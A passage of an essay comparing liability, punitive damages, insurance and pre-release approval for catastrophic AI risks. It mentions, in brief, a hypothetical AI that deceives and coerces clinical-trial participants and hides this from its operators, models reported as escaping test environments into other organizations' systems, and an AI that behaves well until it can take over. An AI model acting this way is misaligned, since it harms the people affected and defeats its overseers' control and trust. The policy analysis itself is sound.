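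A developer that puts the risk at 5% and has assets of 40 is both too optimistic and unable to pay the full damages. It expects to gain 93 by going ahead. Giving it enough money to pay the full damages would lower that expected gain to 45, and correcting only its beliefs would lower it to 79, so neither change alone would stop it.

AI could cause far more damage than any company could pay for. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess regulations, so a policy of that size would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. A catastrophe could also leave no courts to hear the case.

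Guerreiro and colleagues find that ex-ante taxes also work better than liability if a developer can't pay more tax than it earns in revenue. Liability then fails even if everyone has the same beliefs, because the developer ignores any harm above that limit. An ex-ante tax still produces the right decision about the final release, although the developer tests on too many people. The limit affects the release decision only if the expected harm exceeds the revenue, and in that case the tax takes all the revenue and the product should be withdrawn anyway.

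Liability can even make a company in trouble more dangerous. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for but hasn't yet lost in court. It may race faster, hoping to earn enough to survive, because it has little left to lose from a second disaster.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes to solve the judgment-proof problem with punitive damages. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would also charge the developer for the risk of that catastrophe.

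In Weil's example, an AI running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its operators. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, so the company owes $10 million in compensation. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

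This is a clever idea because the company pays while it still has money and the courts still function. The jury has also seen how the system failed, unlike a regulator deciding in advance. The idea partly addresses optimism, since the jury's estimate of the catastrophic risk replaces the developer's. Optimists might also learn from paying a large award, as bidders in the auction experiments learned from losing money.

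But the developer still has to expect the near miss for the damages to deter it. If only one such deployment in ten leads to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion for the average payment to match the expected harm of $2 billion. A developer that put that chance at 1% would expect to pay only $200 million. An award of $20 billion is also twice what Weil thinks insurers will usually cover.

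American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they resist awards that are a large multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example, the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could relax these rules, but prefers legislation because developers need to know the rules in advance.

The proposal also relies on smaller incidents happening before catastrophes. Weil concedes that developers will take too much risk if they are confident that near misses are very unlikely, but sees no strong reason to expect that. In 2026, models got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems, which suggests that Weil is right about at least some dangers. But an AI that behaved well until it could take over would give no such warning.

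Some harm would escape liability. Weil imagines Meta publishing a model's weights, Chinese developers learning from them, and OpenAI then rushing out a system that injures people. No court would plausibly hold Meta responsible, even though its release sped up the race.

In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan asked whether the main problem might be developers' beliefs rather than their incentives. Weil called this a fair critique and agreed that liability alone would have little effect on a company whose leaders didn't believe in the danger, citing LeCun at Meta as an example. Weil would therefore also require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer would estimate the risk too.

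### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, which would protect it under a negligence rule. Weil prefers strict liability because it rewards companies for finding new precautions, whereas negligence rewards them only for adopting established ones.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill from July. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The institute says this would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before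 release. It would for a developer that takes the danger seriously and could pay the damages, but it would do much less to change the plans of one that thinks such an event is almost impossible.

Negligence can work better than strict liability on moderate optimists. If a court would treat skipping the earlier safety measure, which costs 20, as careless, the 5% developer can escape all liability by taking it. The developer values avoiding liability at 50 and the slightly higher chance of success at 3, so it takes the measure, which was worth only 13 to it under strict liability. The 1% developer still refuses, because the measure is worth only about 11 to it even under negligence.

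However, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it may build something that nobody should build. Weil argues that negligence law can't reach that decision because it covers the precautions a developer takes, not whether it should carry out the activity at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, pointing to a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could treat the release of an AI model the same way. The developer's sincere belief that the model was safe would be no defense, because the test is what a reasonably careful person would have done. But an optimistic developer doesn't expect a trial when it decides whether to release the model.

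Ramakrishnan also argues that a negligence rule gives better incentives to companies that couldn't pay for all the damage they might cause. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in damage. A basic safety program costs $10 million and cuts the risk of that damage from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%.

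Under strict liability, the advanced program costs the developer $40 million more than the basic one but saves it only 0.5% of its $5 billion, or $25 million. The developer therefore chooses the basic program, although the advanced one would save society $1 billion in expected harm. Under negligence, if the advanced program were sure to satisfy a court, it would cost $50 million in total. The basic program would cost $60 million, including expected damages, so the developer would choose the advanced one.

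The example is less favorable to negligence than Ramakrishnan suggests, though. The comprehensive program costs $200 million, so a purely self-interested developer would never choose it, even if it removed all liability. If the developer thought the risks were a third of those figures, the basic program would cost it only about $27 million, and it would go back to the basic program.

In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would use different rules, including negligence, strict liability and new legislation, for different applications and harms. That seems sensible for ordinary injuries, where courts will see many cases. For catastrophes, the choice of rule matters less than whether the developer expects to be sued and could pay.

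### Liability and the search for risks

An optimist might become more realistic by testing its models thoroughly, but fear of creating evidence for plaintiffs can discourage it from testing. Ramakrishnan adds that a company is exposed to punitive damages if plaintiffs can prove it knew about a risk. Such knowledge can be expensive. In 2019, according to *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020), a California court ordered Sherwin-Williams to pay hundreds of millions of dollars in a lead paint case that centered on what paint makers had known decades earlier.

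Van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, suggested in 2024 that strict liability might help, since victims wouldn't need to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan now doubts it. Evidence that a model caused harm becomes even more costly to the company if it can't avoid paying by showing it was careful. Strict liability could even encourage a developer to publish a model's weights. When customers use the model on the company's computers, the company can use its logs to trace who did what. Once the weights are published, victims of an attack may never find out which downloaded model the attacker used. Under negligence, the developer at least has to worry that a jury will find the release itself careless.

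A well-designed penalty might reduce this problem. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* models a company that can keep studying a product until its risks are clear and then launch or abandon it. The regulator can penalize the company only if damage occurs, and only up to a limit. Under a condition on the product's costs and benefits, the regulator loses nothing by ignoring the company's reports and just setting penalties for damage. But these penalties still do little to deter a company that is sure its product won't cause any.

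Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that would make ignorance more expensive. A developer that harmed people would owe extra damages if it had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable if it had failed to use a precaution that a comparable developer used. This last idea is a promising way to deal with optimists, because courts would judge them by what a more worried rival did instead of by their own estimate of the risk. It would also give directors a reason to ask why a rival was taking more care.

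Ramakrishnan doesn't think such laws would be enough. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that direct regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. By 2026, Ramakrishnan thought those capabilities were emerging, and wanted government officials or neutral experts to have the power to check, before anyone was hurt, that developers were investigating and reducing the risks.

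## Rules and insurance that replace the developer's own estimate

An optimistic developer can dismiss the threat of a lawsuit, but it still needs approval or coverage if the rules require a regulator to approve its model or an insurer to cover it. The decision to release the model then depends partly on someone else's estimate of the risk. Such rules improve the decision only if the regulator or insurer judges the risk better than the developer does, so much depends on who chooses them and what happens when they are wrong.

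### Approval in two stages

Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a simple approval rule succeeds in the model where their taxes failed. The regulator first runs a trial that caps the number of people who can use a new product. After seeing the results, it either lets the developer sell to everyone or orders the product withdrawn. If the regulator initially expects little harm, it skips the trial.

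A regulator that caps sales doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because a cap limits sales directly. The right tax rate does depend on the developer's beliefs, because a tax works by changing what the developer expects to earn. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and wants to sell to more people than the cap allows, so they all sell up to the cap. A developer could lower its tax bill by pretending to be worried, but it gains nothing by doing so under a cap.

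The product from the tax example shows how a trial could work. There are 1,000 households, each user gains 5, and the expected harm to society from each user is 6. Suppose the actual harm per user is equally likely to be 1 or 11. A trial with 10 users has a 63% chance of revealing the true harm, a trial with 100 users has a 79% chance, and selling to everyone would reveal it for certain. If the trial and the period after it count equally, the best cap is 167 users. The trial then has an average net loss of 167 and an 84% chance of revealing the harm. Half of the time that it does, the harm is 1 and a full release gains 4,000, so the policy gains about 1,500 on average. Banning the product gains nothing, and selling it to everyone in both periods loses 2,000 on average.

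This only works if the regulator can undo the trial. If a release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best policy is to skip the trial and allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer could first run the model on its own computers for a limited group, and publish the weights only if that went well.

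The model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so it leaves out the regulator's mistakes. A real regulator that estimated the harm at 4 per user instead of 6 would skip the trial and approve the product for everyone. An overly pessimistic regulator would do less damage with a trial than with a ban, because the results could change its mind.

Finally, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial does harm in proportion to the number of users. That is reasonable for a chatbot that misinforms people, but a single copy of a very dangerous model might cause a catastrophe.

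The earlier project gains 100 if it succeeds, loses 1,000 if it fails and has a 15% risk of failure. If the regulator approves every model that passes a trial, the safe models bring an expected gain of 85. The expected loss is 150 multiplied by the share of dangerous models that the trial doesn't safely catch, either because they behave well during the trial or because they cause the catastrophe during it. The trial is therefore better than a ban only if it safely catches at least 43% of dangerous models.

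### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily did something close to the first stage. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It didn't plan to make the model generally available.

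Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations. A week later, Anthropic released two successors, according to the unofficial site mythos.one. The public one, Fable 5, passes high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Trusted partners get Mythos 5, which lifts those safeguards in some areas.

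Guerreiro and colleagues cite Glasswing as a real example of the limited release in their model. The trial provided information about a later release and also made that release less harmful, because the partners used their early access to fix their software. The model leaves out this second benefit.

But Anthropic chose the partners, set the size of the trial and decided when the successors were safe enough for the public. If it had been too optimistic, nothing in the project would have stopped it. The government overruled the company that month by forcing Fable and Mythos off public access, but only after the release. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of security work, but that role would not in itself give the body a say over releases.

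### Compulsory insurance

A developer that has to buy insurance pays a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own. If the insurer agrees with society that the project has a 15% risk, the premium for covering the whole loss is at least 150. Like a tax of that size, the premium stops even a developer that puts the risk at 5%.

Trout (2024) recommends compulsory insurance in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, partly to counter the winner's curse among developers. A premium turns a very uncertain future cost into a certain present one. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that overconfident people tend to buy too little insurance, so a voluntary scheme wouldn't reach the most optimistic developers.

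Insurance can also make people careless, since someone else pays for the damage. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers more than make up for this carelessness by inspecting their customers, setting conditions and rewarding precautions. Insurers put the most effort into this when they specialize in one industry, have a few large customers and could lose a very large sum on a single accident. Trout sees the most room for improvement in catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish companies whose products hurt them.

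A developer that cuts corners also puts its rivals' businesses at risk, because one accident could damage the whole industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the entire American nuclear industry. Trout adds that the unilateralist's curse would make this a problem even if all developers were purely altruistic. An idealistic founder who wrongly believes they have solved AI safety could cause the accident that ruins the industry's reputation. An insurer shared by the whole industry would give the other developers a way to object before the founder went ahead.

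### The nuclear precedent

American utilities at first largely refused to build nuclear plants because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, made clear who was liable and provided government support for losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects plants and charges more for the riskier ones.

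Trout gives one example of insurers judging risk better than officials. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers were allowing for about one serious accident in every 400 years of running a nuclear reactor. The latest government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of accident data found the insurers' figure more accurate.

This is encouraging, but premiums include a margin for uncertainty and profit, so the insurers probably expected fewer accidents than the study inferred. The inferred rate of one accident per 400 reactor-years also fits the later record badly. Roughly 100 American reactors have run for more than 40 years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown, whereas that rate implies about ten. Safety improvements after 1979 may explain part of the difference.

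Insurance didn't prevent the Three Mile Island accident either. Afterward, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. It also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which covers only members of the institute. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive fired by sharing warnings that the company had ignored. Trout considers the industry's self-regulation unusually effective, but it is backed by a government agency that can revoke a plant's license.

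### When insurers are wrong

Insurers also face a winner's curse. A developer that collects several quotes will take the cheapest, which tends to come from the insurer that most underestimates the risk. Suppose the true risk is 15% and five insurers' estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction. The lowest estimate will typically be about 4.2%, giving a premium of 42 for the project above. The developer that puts the risk at 5% then expects to gain 53, so it builds. Insurers do charge extra for uncertain risks, and Trout thinks they developed this habit to avoid the curse.

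Insurers also avoid many of the risks that matter most here. Trout considers it all but guaranteed that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and finds that more policies now exclude AI explicitly. Insurers do worst with dangers they haven't thought of. Before September 11, 2001, American commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices.

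Trout would therefore require only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance, with at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Insurers probably wouldn't voluntarily sell much more than $500 million of cover, so the government could encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers form a pool if the developers didn't.

Trout would also bar developers from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. This condition is essential because a developer with a captive would still be relying on its own estimate of the risk. A mutual has a milder version of this problem, since the developers would elect its board. But they would also pay for each other's accidents, so each would have a reason to be strict with the others.

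The price of this insurance would hardly restrain a large developer. Even at 10% of the amount covered, $2 billion of insurance would cost $200 million, a small sum for a company with revenue in the hundreds of billions. The insurer's inspections and its power to refuse cover would restrain the developer more. Trout also estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, far less than a catastrophe could cost.

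### Pooled estimates and joint decisions

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure harms too large for private insurers to cover and charge developers a fee for each training run. The risk estimate would come from a survey of experts, including the developers. Nobody could pay out after human extinction, so the fee for that risk is in effect a tax.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. If 40% of experts say the risk is above 1%, but the experts predicted that only 25% would say so, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. An expert who expects most others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too. Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests leaving each developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee,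 filling most of the panel with independent experts, and fining anyone who colludes.

This would make answers more honest, but not necessarily more accurate, because it can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share. Whoever picks the panel also strongly influences the fee. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did, so a fee for that risk would be about eight times as high if it were based on the experts' estimate.

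Developers could also share their evidence and decide together whether a model is safe to release. But companies that agree to hold back a product may be keeping prices high, and American antitrust law can punish competitors for such agreements. Trout thinks an insurance requirement could protect cooperation on safety from antitrust law by having it go through the insurer. Letting developers share test results but having an outside body make the decision would be safer still, since rivals have a commercial reason to vote against a release.

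### How many reviewers should have a veto

A developer that can choose its own reviewer can keep asking until one says yes, so the most optimistic reviewer decides, whereas if every reviewer has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides. The table shows how three unbiased reviewers would perform if half of models are worth +1 and half −1, with the same independent errors as in the earlier examples. In the last column, each harmful model does ten times as much damage but is no easier to recognize.

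| Who must approve | Good models approved | Harmful models approved | Average gain | Average gain if harmful models are ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 84% | 16% | 0.34 | −0.37 |
| Any one of three | almost 100% | 40% | 0.30 | −1.52 |
| All three | 60% | 0.4% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Two of three | 93% | 7% | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Three vetoes block 40% of the good models. People easily overlook this failure because they don't know what they would have gained from a product that never came out. When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a majority vote is clearly better.

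Vetoes do better than a majority vote when harmful models are much worse than good models are good. But requiring stronger evidence for approval is a better way to be careful than adding more bodies with a veto. If each reviewer approved only models they estimated to be worth more than 0.5, a majority vote would gain 0.32 even in the last column.

### The law in late 2026

European law comes closest to the two-stage rule. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act bans some uses and provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision before fully releasing them. But companies apply to join a sandbox, so it isn't a compulsory first stage. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. It lets the European Commission demand that a developer restrict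 or withdraw a model, but developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release.

In the United States, federal testing is officially voluntary, although the government has used export controls and informal pressure to restrict particular models. The laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly require transparency, which AEI defends as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The pace of change is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against letting a regulator judge each model. Compulsory insurance for AI catastrophes is still only a proposal.

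Members of Congress have proposed several plans that would go further. A draft bill from June would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. This would leave fewer governments able to block a good model, but would also make states less able to compensate for a lax federal regulator. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

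A July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Such an order would come too late if others had already copied the model's weights. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

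The plan closest to pre-release approval comes from a group of Senate negotiators. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court, which would give them some protection against an overly cautious regulator. As of September, the negotiators had not published the text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.
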